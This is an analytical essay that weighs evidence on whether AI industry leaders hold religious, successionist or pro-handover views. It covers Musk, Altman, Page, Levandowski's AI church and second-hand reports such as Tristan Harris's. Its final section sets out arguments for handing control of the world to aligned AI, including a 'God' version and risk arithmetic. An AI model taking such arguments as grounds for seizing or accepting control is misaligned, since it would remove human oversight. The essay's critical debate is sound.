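Sutton and Altman have explained their hopes for humanity's future at length, so readers can check what they mean. Most religious remarks about AI, however, are only a few words from an interview, such as "godlike" or "digital god", and critics often quote them as statements of religious belief. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, for example, Torres argues that powerful people in Silicon Valley share a vision that resembles religion because it includes a "God" and promises immortality. Torres's evidence includes Musk's phrase "digital god" and Altman's "a magic intelligence in the sky". The strength of this evidence depends on what the speakers meant.

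### What people mean by calling AI a god

Some people who use religious language about AI may mean it literally. They may revere AI, or think people ought to worship and obey it. The best sign of this is conduct, such as founding a congregation, holding ceremonies or giving money. A worshipper would presumably also profess the same belief if a sceptical interviewer asked directly.

More often, "god" is a way of describing great power. One way to check is to replace the word with something like "far more intelligent than any person" and see whether the remark loses any meaning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, said "It really is godlike" in Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025). He said he was trying to warn people about the risks so that they would put pressure on politicians. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, prefers to speak of "the arrival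 of an alien intelligence", according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025). Both men seem to be looking for a way to describe something powerful and unfamiliar, which either "godlike" or "alien" can convey.

Religious language can also be promotion. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, told the Associated Press that twenty years ago this kind of fantasy earned nobody much money, whereas now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) Promotion is more likely when speakers are selling the AI they describe as godlike, say it will arrive soon, and are talking to investors or customers. But a sincere believer who ran an AI company would talk the same way, so these signs don't rule out belief. It would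 be stronger evidence of promotion if a speaker talked of gods to investors and of office software to regulators. Geraci thinks money is only part of the explanation, and that AI may appeal to people who have given up ordinary religion.

Finally, the speaker may be warning about AI or mocking someone else's belief. Words such as "as if" and "they think" are good clues, and so is the choice of supernatural being. Neither Musk nor Thiel, for example, was recommending worship. Musk's best-known religious remark is about a demon, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) took the title *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* from it. Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist.

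These readings can overlap, as they do in Hinton's case, and some remarks don't fit any of them well. When the Associated Press asked Ray Kurzweil whether he considered AI his religion, he "eventually conceded" that he did. He explained that his expectations about technology affect how he feels about being here, what he does and how he can influence others. This is a sincere statement about what gives his life purpose, so it means more than a slogan, even though the interviewer supplied the word "religion". But many people could say something similar about medicine or politics, and Kurzweil did not mention worship.

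### Musk on gods, demons and robots

Musk popularised the phrase "digital god", but he used it as an accusation. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* (April 2023) reported that Musk attributed this ambition to Larry Page, with whom he had fallen out over AI safety. In the Truthdig essay, Torres says that Musk's company xAI aims to build a superintelligence, then immediately quotes "digital god" as Musk's own description of superintelligence. The passage does not mention that Musk had used the phrase to criticise a rival.

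Musk returned to the subject on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from Tablet magazine. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) reported, based on a preview, that he thought people might eventually worship AI. According to Ilyukhin (2026), in *Маск пошутил, что ИИ рано или поздно объявит себя богом*, Musk said some people would accept AI as a deity because people are ready to worship practically anything. He then told an old joke in which researchers build increasingly clever AIs and ask each one whether there is a God, until one answers that there is now.

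Musk was predicting what other people would do, and he gave no sign that he would join them. The prediction was also fairly safe, since an AI church already existed.

Musk's own religious views came up in the same conversation when the host, Liel Leibovitz, asked on what grounds anyone who did not believe in creation by God could rank human consciousness above a very advanced AI. Giatti reports in *Were humans created in God's image?* that Musk thought there was a "good chance" that God did make people in his image, and was willing to call whatever created the universe God. Musk added that Tesla is making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in the image of humans, "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods." In one interview, he applied the word to the creator of the universe, to the people who build robots and, in a joke, to a computer. Quoting the word without its context could therefore misrepresent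 what he believes.

The interview also helps interpret Musk's October post about humanity as a "biological bootloader", which left unclear what should happen to people afterwards. In the transcript published in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he still says that people may be a bootloader and expects machine intelligence to exceed all biological intelligence millions of times over. But he sides with humanity, and his ideal is a superintelligent AI that watches over people. He suggests that an AI's goal could be to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. These remarks make it harder to read the October post as a wish to be rid of people.

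An immensely powerful guardian resembles what many religions mean by a god, but Musk wants this one to protect human freedom, and he does not ask anyone to obey it. He looks elsewhere for the meaning of life. He says in Huxiu that he had an existential crisis at eleven or twelve, made it worse by reading Schopenhauer and Nietzsche, and recovered with the help of Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He took from it the idea that people do not yet know what to ask about the universe, and should enlarge consciousness and explore space until they do. Both AI and rockets could serve this purpose.

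### Altman's "magic intelligence" and Zuckerberg's complaint

Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" is weaker evidence of religious belief than its popularity suggests. Torres and the Associated Press both quote it without the surrounding sentence, and the Associated Press explains that Altman was referring to his company's technology. He was therefore describing a product he sells, which fits promotion at least as well as faith. "In the sky" may suggest heaven, but it could also refer to the cloud, through which customers reach OpenAI's models. Torres calls the wording "vaguely religious", which is about right.

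RAND notes that Altman has also compared starting a technology company to starting a religion. The comparison is about founders and their followers, and it would apply equally well to an electric car company. But it suggests that he sees some business value in devotion, which is a reason to be careful about taking any founder's lofty language at face value.

In October 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a post that it made him "very uncomfortable" when people gave AI models religious authority or let the models' judgment replace their own (reproduced in Reece, 2026). He called this "a real safety issue". The two worries are connected, because someone who treats a chatbot's answer as revelation has no reason to check it. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, reported that spirituality had become a key part of the debate on AI safety in the preceding days.

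The post is evidence that Altman does not worship AI, but it reveals little about his other views. A person can think it foolish to pray to AI and still expect it to become vastly more intelligent than people, and hope to merge with it. Altman also had a commercial reason to write the post, since a company that sells advice to the public does not want to look like a cult.

On a podcast in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, mocked competitors who talk about building "this one true AI", saying "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something". The Associated Press points out that he was promoting Meta's own AI at the time. He named nobody and had an interest in making competitors look strange, so his remark is poor evidence of what they believed. It does show that grand talk about AI had become common enough by 2024 for a chief executive to make fun of it. A picture caption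 in Torres's Truthdig essay nonetheless lists Zuckerberg with Musk and Altman among those who believe in the new creed. The essay's only support for including him is a passage about the metaverse, his failed virtual-reality project.

### The Associated Press collection

At the end of August 2025, the Associated Press published an article on religious language and an accompanying set of quotations from eight speakers. Many newspapers carried one or both in the following days. The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* reprints the quotations.

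| Speaker | Position | What the speaker says | Religious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI researcher | Thinking machines may end the idea that God made people special | Yes, about existing religion |
| Ray Kurzweil | Author and inventor | People will be a million times more powerful by 2045 | None |
| Peter Thiel | Investor | Some modern technology has an apocalyptic side worth relating to the Bible | Yes, about the Bible |
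| Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT | The four big AI chief executives are like prophets with rival gospels | Yes, in criticism |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | Others in the industry talk as if they were creating God | Yes, in criticism |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | AI could defeat most diseases and lift billions out of poverty | None |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Humans are ceasing to be the smartest thing on Earth | None |
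| Dylan Baker | Engineer at a critical AI institute | Fear of the future draws people to fantastical ideas, as it does to cults | Yes, in criticism |

None of the eight says they worship AI, or even calls it a god when speaking for themselves. Hinton, Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman are making predictions, and Tegmark, Zuckerberg and Baker are criticising other people. Thiel is the hardest to classify, but he is using the Bible to interpret technology, not treating technology as a replacement for it. Amodei's passage comes from an essay in which he also warns against grandiose language.

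Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman, the three people who use no religious words, are also the most hopeful. Their predictions resemble religious promises because they foresee the defeat of disease, great new powers or a turning point in history, and a critic can reasonably point this out. But a forecast that AI will cure diseases is also an ordinary claim about medicine, which could turn out to be true or false regardless of the resemblance.

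Tegmark's remark about prophets mainly accuses the four chief executives of self-importance. He complains that each tells the same story, that AI is so dangerous and scary "that I have to do it and nobody else", and this criticism would be just as serious if all four were secular. Elsewhere in the Associated Press article, he also accuses some companies of a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God", though he calls it "quite fringe". Fringe beliefs can still matter a great deal if the few people who hold them run large companies. Tegmark campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and he is interpreting the companies' aims, not reporting what anyone told him.

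Eight quotations can't show how common a belief is. But the reporters were looking for religious language and could choose from some of the most quotable people in the field. If leading figures often professed faith in AI in public, the reporters should have found a better example. They would probably have missed an obscure engineer who professed it.

### Way of the Future

The clearest literal case is Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who became rich and well known through his work on self-driving cars. *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024) recounts that in 2015 he filed papers in California for a nonprofit religious corporation called Way of the Future. He was still working on Google's self-driving cars at the time, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023). The corporation's mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence"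 and to improve society through "understanding and worship of the Godhead".

Hardly anyone noticed the state filings for two years. Solon (2017), in the Guardian, credits Wired's Backchannel with finding them. By then, Levandowski was at the centre of a lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, Google's self-driving car business. In a November 2017 article for Wired, Harris (2017) described further papers, filed with the US tax authorities that May, that named Levandowski as the religion's "Dean" and as chief executive of the corporation behind it.

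Levandowski told Wired he was serious. Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* reports that the church would have its own gospel, "The Manual", and hold public ceremonies, probably in its own building. He did not expect the god itself "next week or next year". HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* quotes the church's statement of beliefs, which called for a "peaceful and respectful transition" in who runs the planet, "from people to people + 'machines'". People would keep a share of control, so even the one openly AI-worshipping church wanted a smaller transfer of control than Sutton predicts.

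Levandowski's definition of a god was modest. In a Wired interview that Epstein quotes in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he said that people would create something that would "effectively be a god", by which he meant something a billion times smarter than humans, not something that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. Hinton could have said almost the same thing as a warning. But Levandowski's religious language was literal, because he registered a church, told the tax authorities that its purpose was worship, and planned a liturgy.

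Levandowski's church never held regular meetings or had a building, according to Techyes. He began closing it in June 2020, and it ceased to exist at the end of that year. According to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Closes His Church of AI*, which cites state and federal records, all its money, $175,172, went to a legal fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. Epstein says that Levandowski earned hundreds of millions of dollars from self-driving technology. Even if all the church's money came from him, it was less than a thousandth of those earnings. By the time the closure became news, in February 2021, he had received a presidential pardon that spared him 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets about self-driving cars.

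In late 2023, Anthony Levandowski announced that he was restarting his church under the same name. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* reports his claim that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. The count is his own, and he did not say how many of them build AI. They could equally be enthusiastic users of chatbots, which had reached the general public a year earlier.

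Way of the Future shows that at least one successful AI engineer took the worship of AI seriously enough to set up an institution for it. It also suggests that few of his colleagues were interested, since the first version of the church never acquired a regular congregation even though he was famous in the industry and the press gave him a lot of publicity. His legal troubles may have put people off, so the church's failure is an imperfect test of interest.

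The church's size is weak evidence of how many people hold transhumanist views or support AI successors. People with those views don't need a church, and many would find one embarrassing in an industry known for being secular. The University of Chicago Divinity School published a commentary that counted Levandowski among "thousands of AI specialists" with grand dreams of robots enhancing human life. The number is an impression, but it could be right even if few people attended the church.

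Engineers can also take a spiritual interest in AI without treating it as a god. Blake Lemoine, who tested a language model called LaMDA at Google, announced in 2022 that it was conscious and felt compassion for humanity, and Google later fired him. RAND recounts that he had been teaching the model to meditate, which put him in the role of its teacher.

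## Private remarks reported by others

Levandowski and Lemoine stated their beliefs under their own names. Many critics think the most revealing remarks come from people who would never do so, and some of the most quoted evidence about AI builders is what they reportedly told a friend, a fellow party guest or a stranger in church.

Reports of private remarks can go wrong in ways that published essays can't. The speaker may have been joking or thinking aloud, the listener may have misunderstood, and each person who repeats the remark may leave something out. Readers need to know how many people relayed it, what those people gained by doing so, and whether anyone else who was there remembers the same thing.

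### Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), describes an argument about AI between Musk and Larry Page at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page was then running Google and had been Musk's friend for more than ten years. As other guests listened, Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing, and finally called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who puts his own species ahead of digital life.

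This is the best-supported version of the quarrel. The reporters spoke to more than 80 people for the article, including two who were at the party, but they don't say who remembered which remark, so some details may come from Musk. Many guests were amused and took the quarrel for another of the esoteric debates common at Silicon Valley parties.

In this version, Page predicts merging and competition but never says he would accept human extinction. Musk drew that conclusion himself. His worry is reasonable, because the losers of a competition for resources may die out, but Page may have expected merged humans to be among the winners.

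Accounts disagree about when the quarrel happened. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) summarises Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which places it at a birthday party in 2013. Soon afterwards, by Isaacson's account, Musk urged Demis Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, saying that Page should not control the future of AI. There may have been two arguments, since Musk often stayed at Page's house and they talked about AI late into the night. Musk says Page's insult led him to found OpenAI, which is easier to believe if the insult came a few months before the company began than if it came two years before.

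Accounts also differ on what ended the friendship. According to Metz and colleagues, the men stopped speaking soon after the party, and Musk later called the insult "the last straw". But Musk told Isaacson that Page refused to see him because he had hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI scientists, for OpenAI. That would be a much more ordinary business dispute.

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* provides some separate evidence of Page's general outlook. According to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Tegmark describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that the best minds should win. The essay dates this conversation to 2017, but that is probably a mistake because the book came out that year.

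Tegmark's account is close to the newspaper's but stronger in one respect, because "desirable" plainly expresses approval. He isn't neutral, since he has campaigned against the race to superintelligence and is friendly with Musk, whose praise for Tegmark's *Life 3.0* appears on the publisher's page for the book. But he published his account seven years before Musk sued OpenAI, so he did not write it to help Musk's case.

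### What Musk said under oath

In April 2026, Musk testified about a conversation with Page in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, whom he accused of turning a charity into a business. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk said he had asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" Musk testified that Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he had called this insane, and that Page had then called him a speciesist for caring more about humans than about AI. TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* noted that Musk had told the story many times before, but that this was the first time he had told it under oath.

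This is much stronger than what Musk said in the 2023 interviews that Thier quotes. In those he called Page "cavalier" about the dangers and said "at least my perception was" that Page did not take safety seriously enough, which is very different from being willing to accept extinction. Musk may have left the worst remark out of those interviews, or he may have come to remember it as more extreme as he retold the story.

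Even the published wording of a remark can vary between sources. Thier prints Musk's "digital god" remark with "become" added in square brackets, which suggests that Page hopes to become a god himself. In the Christian Post's headline about the same accusation, Page wanted to build one.

Musk's oath adds less credibility to his account than it seems to, because perjury requires a witness to say something he knows is false, and no recording of the conversation has come to light. He therefore ran little risk if he exaggerated an eleven-year-old remark, and none if he misremembered it. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that he spoke in a monotone for most of the day and became most animated when he talked about Page. That could be because he felt strongly about the subject or because he had told the story often.

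Musk also had an interest in the case. He was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He renounced personal damages and pledged any award to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way*, so he didn't stand to collect the money. But he owned a competing company, xAI, which a heavy defeat for OpenAI would probably have helped. The story about Page was also useful to him because it explained why he had wanted OpenAI to be "the opposite of Google", an open-source nonprofit.

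The story could have served that purpose without the line about extinction. Musk only needed to portray Page as careless about safety and in control of most of the world's AI talent. Musk therefore had a reason to make Page look bad, but no strong legal reason to invent this particular remark.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk's motives but did not try to show that he had misquoted Page. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes hours of questioning in which Savitt suggested that Musk cared at least as much about profiting from AI as OpenAI's team did, and that his fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) concluded that the questioning cast some doubt on Musk's version of events. The judge, who limited what an expert could say about extinction,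 called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite the risks. These are good reasons to doubt Musk's account of his own motives, but they don't bear directly on what Page said.

Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Obama has since said it was. Hindustan Times' *Barack Obama recalls Elon Musk’s early fears about AI* (2026) reports that Obama remembers Musk being genuinely alarmed when they met and warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity. This makes Musk a somewhat more credible witness to his own early fears, but Obama can't confirm what Page said.

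On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason, Fortune (2026) reported. The case ended before jurors could consider its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict therefore doesn't count for or against Musk's story about Page. Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The trial also made public emails and other company papers, which are better evidence of motives than an old conversation.

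Page has not publicly given his side. He was not a party to the case and would gain little from reopening the argument, so his silence isn't an admission. The closest he has come to a statement was in 2014, when he said at a TED event that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and "that's a worthy goal". This suggests he did not think human extinction was fine, though he could have valued a backup for humanity and still believed that digital minds should eventually inherit the universe.

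Page probably welcomed digital minds and regarded some of the caution about them as a prejudice. The newspaper and Tegmark give similar accounts, and Musk's agrees with them on these points. Only Musk claims that Page would accept the death of every human. If Page did say this, it is evidence for the leadership claim as of 2015, when he ran one of the most important AI companies, though he no longer does.

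The quarrel is weaker evidence of why Google pursued AI. Metz and colleagues report that Page wanted DeepMind after he saw its software play Atari games. Mark Zuckerberg, who later mocked competitors for talking as if they were creating God, offered DeepMind's founders a bigger payout than Google did. They turned it down because he would not accept their conditions on safety and military use. So two companies wanted DeepMind badly, and only one had a leader with Page's reported views.

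### Tristan Harris and a friend's interviews

The other widely quoted report is harder to check because Tristan Harris, who tells it, doesn't name the other people in it. Harris is a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology that serves people better. In November 2025 he was a guest on *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript.

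Bartlett asked what motivates the chief executives of AI companies, and Harris quoted a friend who had interviewed many of the people at the very top. When the friend pressed them hard on why they were doing this, many fell back on "determinism", then on "the inevitable replacement of biological life with digital life", and finally on "that being a good thing anyways". The friend thought that at heart they had an emotional desire to meet the most intelligent entity they had ever encountered, and "some ego religious intuition that they'll somehow be a part of it". According to the friend, they found it thrilling to start a fire and felt they would die either way, so they would rather "light it and see what happens".

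If this account is accurate, it is strong evidence, because it attributes successionism and a hope of merging to the people who run the companies, and both came up as answers to a direct question about motive. But listeners get the remark at third hand. An executive spoke to the friend, the friend told Harris and some other friends, and Harris told Bartlett's audience.

The quotation is also the friend's summary of many conversations, not any executive's own words. Harris doesn't say how many conversations there were, which companies were involved or how many people gave each answer. One executive may have called digital life inevitable, another may have welcomed it, and a third may have talked about the thrill, but the summary reads as if one person believed all of it.

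In the friend's account, the executives "retreat" to these answers, so they must have given other reasons first. Harris doesn't say what those were. The friend apparently took the last answer as the honest one, but people who have run out of arguments often say that something will happen anyway. That can be an excuse for work they would do for other reasons, such as money or curiosity.

Bartlett told Harris that this was "the perfect description of the private conversations" and that it had given him goosebumps. His agreement is some evidence, because he knows many people in business, but he had already explained that his stories usually came "one step removed", from a trusted friend who had met a chief executive. In the stories he told before he heard the quotation, company heads talk in public about curing cancer, while in private they think the chance of disaster is well above 5% and feel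 trapped in a race. These stories support the part of the quotation about determinism and fear, but not the part about digital replacement being good.

Harris then said he had heard that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, faced with a 20% chance that everyone would die and an 80% chance of utopia, would "clearly accelerate". Bartlett said a successful friend had told him almost exactly the same thing about the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. Both men may have been passing on the same conversation, so the second account may not corroborate the first. If genuine, the remark is alarming because it shows recklessness about the risk of extinction, though a person who gambles on utopia for humanity wants people to survive.

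Harris reports less exotic remarks from the insiders he has spoken to himself. In an interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he says that people inside the major AI laboratories called him in January 2023. They told him that the race between companies was out of control and that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, was dangerous. They wanted him to use his connections in Washington to raise the alarm. Harris also told Bartlett that many people in the laboratories are friends of his, some of them "at the very top level", but he relied on someone else's interviews for his strongest claim about what they want.

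The claim also changed as it was repeated. Bartlett's programme opened with clips, in one of which Tristan Harris says "they prefer to light the fire and see what happens", according to a transcript by the transcription service Cockatoo. The clip does not mention the friend. In the April 2026 interview with Williamson, Harris attributed the "ego-religious intuition" to people inside OpenAI, who would "have built the god that supersedes and replaces humanity". In the friend's version, the intuition was that they would somehow be part of the new entity. Later that month, Sam Harris (2026), in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, listed "the psychology of tech CEOs indifferent to extinction risk" among the topics of his conversation with Tristan Harris. A listener who first met the claim there would not know that it began, at least in part, with one unnamed interviewer's impressions.

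One of Harris's other examples can be checked against a record, unlike what the executives told his friend. He told Williamson that Peter Thiel "stutters for 17 seconds" when Ross Douthat asks whether the human species should survive. Williamson interrupted to say that he had seen the whole clip and that it had made complete sense to him, because Thiel was talking about suffering. Harris did not mention the "Yes" that appears in the exchange Torres printed. He and Williamson had seen the same video and described it quite differently.

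Harris campaigns on AI and helped behind the scenes with a documentary about it that reached cinemas in March 2026, so he has an interest in being heard. Nothing suggests that he made the story up, and he is often fairer to the executives than people who quote him. When Bartlett asked whether Altman cares about humanity, Harris said he thought that "these people on some level all care about humanity". He attributes the race mostly to competition, in which each company expects an immense prize and fears that someone worse will win it.

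### A rumour about Dario Amodei

Private remarks are easier to test when they are attributed to a named person. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, say that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. 瓦砾村夫 (2026), in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, describes the uproar that followed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the story completely false and said that whoever had told Baker was lying. He posted a passage from Amodei's own writing about the danger of concentrated economic power. Amodei also responded himself, which he seldom does.

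Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, so he had some reason to pass on an unflattering story about a competitor. He also said he would not bet on the prediction. His "several people" may have been in the room together, or may all have heard the story from one person. Douglas had an interest too, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he could not have been present at every conversation Amodei has had. It remains uncertain whether the accusation is true, but it drew an answer within days, while the executives in Harris's story can't respond because nobody knows who they are.

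If Amodei made the rumoured remark, he was imagining complete commercial success, which does not require belief in digital successors or a machine god.

### A technology leader at Mass

Some private remarks have a reliable witness but still prove little, because they can be read in opposite ways. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended a closed meeting about AI ethics at the Vatican. On the first morning, she went to an optional Mass and saw one of the technology leaders attending the meeting there. She wrote that he was the sort of man who usually wears a black T-shirt, but that day he wore a brown suit and tie.

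He turned out not to be Catholic, so Sullivan asked why he had come. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport quotes his answer from her newsletter: "We're building something that is going to change life as we know it." He wanted to "keep in touch with what humans have always cared about", and he thought the church looked after those values.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, found this "chilling". He thinks the AI industry is full of religious fervour, and that its leaders act as priests and prophets of a "digital deity they imagine they've summoned". On this reading, the man in the brown suit feels so important that he needs to consult the wisdom of the past before he remakes the world. This complaint about grandiosity is fair. The phrase "what humans have always cared about" might also sound like an outsider describing humans.

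The more natural reading is that the man thinks his work is powerful and worries that he will lose sight of what matters to other people. On this reading, he gets up early to sit quietly at a Catholic Mass because people have reflected on those things there for centuries. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity would have little reason to do this, and the same is presumably true of someone who worshipped AI. Newport doesn't report the man saying anything about gods, successors or merging.

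Sullivan heard the answer herself and published it in her newsletter, where Newport read it. She doesn't name the man, so readers can't compare his answer with what his company does, but there is little reason to doubt that he said something like it. The disagreement is about what the answer means, which a recording of the conversation would not settle.

### How likely is it to meet one believer?

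Even if every story of this kind is true, the stories are weak evidence of how common the views are, because people in the AI world talk to a great many colleagues. If 5% of insiders hold a view, someone with 60 contacts has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one who holds it (1 − 0.95^60), assuming the contacts are independent of each other.

| Share of insiders who hold the view | Chance of meeting at least one among 10 people | Among 60 people | Among 100 people |
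|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last column is realistic for a well-connected person. In another transcript from The Singju Post, Tristan Harris says that he and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" in early 2023. Even if only one insider in a hundred wanted AI to replace humanity, Harris and Raskin would probably have met one.

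A story about a single believer therefore can't show whether a view is fringe or popular. Someone with 60 contacts has a 95% chance of being able to tell such a story if 5% of insiders hold the view, and a nearly 100% chance if half of them do, so hearing it should barely change a listener's estimate of which is true. The story is slightly more useful as evidence against very small shares, since it is about twice as likely if the share is 5% as if it is 1%.

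Harris's friend made a bigger claim, that "a lot" of the people he spoke to gave these answers. If he interviewed 60 executives and 5% held the view, he should have met about three who did. Three vivid conversations might feel like a lot, or the view might be much more common among executives than elsewhere. The friend could settle this by publishing how many interviews he did and how many people gave each answer, without naming anyone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has kept a rough tally of this kind, which is more useful than even a very memorable conversation.

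Real contacts are also not independent, because people meet through friends, employers and parties, and those who share an unusual view tend to know each other. Someone in such a circle may meet dozens of believers, while an equally sociable person at the same company meets none. This could explain why honest observers of San Francisco come away with such different impressions. The same problem applies to the anonymous staff opinions that Axios and Ruxandra Teslo have reported.

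Selective retelling makes rare views look more common than they are. If an interviewer hears 57 people talk about medicine, salaries and interesting mathematics, and three look forward to digital life replacing humanity, the interviewer will tell friends about the three. The friends will repeat the most startling account, and a podcast producer will open the programme with the best line from it. Even if everyone involved is honest, the audience hears only from the least typical people.

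### Why private reports still deserve some weight

The best argument for counting private remarks is that people may be candid only in private. If those who would accept humanity's replacement keep quiet about it in public, researchers who count only public statements will never find them. Bartlett's stories are vague, but they describe this kind of gap between what company heads say on podcasts and what they say at dinner, though about AI's dangers rather than about replacing humanity.

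Missing confirmation is also weak evidence that a report is false. When Savitt asked who else had said that Musk warned Obama about AI, the lack of an answer seemed to count against Musk, but the other man in the room later backed him up. Page's account of the quarrel, or the notes of Harris's friend, might one day confirm those stories too.

Several reports can also support each other if they are independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that any one report is badly wrong. If three reports come from unconnected witnesses, the chance that all of them are badly wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If all three come from the same person, it is still 40%. The accounts of Page's general outlook are closer to independent reports, because guests at the party and Tegmark could speak from firsthand knowledge. The stories about the 20% gamble could easily all come from one source.

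However, people are not always more sincere in private. An executive may exaggerate to impress a friend, or argue for an extreme position because it is fun to defend. Page's fellow guests seem to have thought he was doing something like that. But if the two accounts describe different occasions, he returned to the same ideas with Tegmark, which makes it less likely that he was only being provocative.

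## Company positions and staff views on handing control to AI

Reports that AI leaders would accept humanity's replacement are few and hard to check. Support for handing control to AI is much easier to find, because some well-known writers defend it openly. This is one reason the accusation came to focus mainly on handover in late 2026.

Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent. Teslo found people in San Francisco discussing self-improving AI as perhaps only a few months away, so the question of who would be in charge afterwards began to look practical. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in mid-November, which gave investors a reason to care about its leaders' opinions. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that, days before the sale, the venture capitalist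 Bill Gurley warned that many people in the field believe humanity "should—or inevitably will—hand control of the world over to AI itself".

Politicians and the general press soon took up the subject. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". By 1 December, Time had published *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, in which Marshall (2026) wrote that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society.

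Gurley's "should—or inevitably will" joins approval to prediction, and much of the argument that followed did the same.

### The argument for a handover

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for handover in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. The essay relies on a distinction, which Parekh summarises, between successionists and handoverists. Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even if that means overriding human interests, and almost everyone who works on AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs (those that reliably want what is good for people) might serve those interests best if they were in control. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

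On this view, government is a service. People want safe streets, fair courts and protection from disasters, and they put up with politicians to get them. If machines could provide these better, people could automate government for the same reasons they automate driving.

Alexander describes five versions, which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". They would presumably leave people with very different amounts of freedom. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from things like violence and theft, and leaves them to run the rest of their lives. In the "God" version, people build a godlike AI, determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this version, though she isn't certain she has understood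 him correctly.

The "God" version is hard to fault if one accepts that the AI is benevolent and far wiser than people, because narrower instructions from people would then usually make the result worse. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone could ever know that these premises were true.

A supporter of a handover can also point out that leaving people in charge is dangerous. If, purely for illustration, human government had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe each year, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a century (0.99^100). A handover with a 20% chance of going fatally wrong, and no risk afterwards, would raise that to 80%. But the same numbers can also justify waiting. Another year of human government would be worth its 1% risk if the extra testing reduced the handover's chance of failure from 20% to 19%. Someone who accepts the case for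 a handover could therefore still oppose one in the near future.

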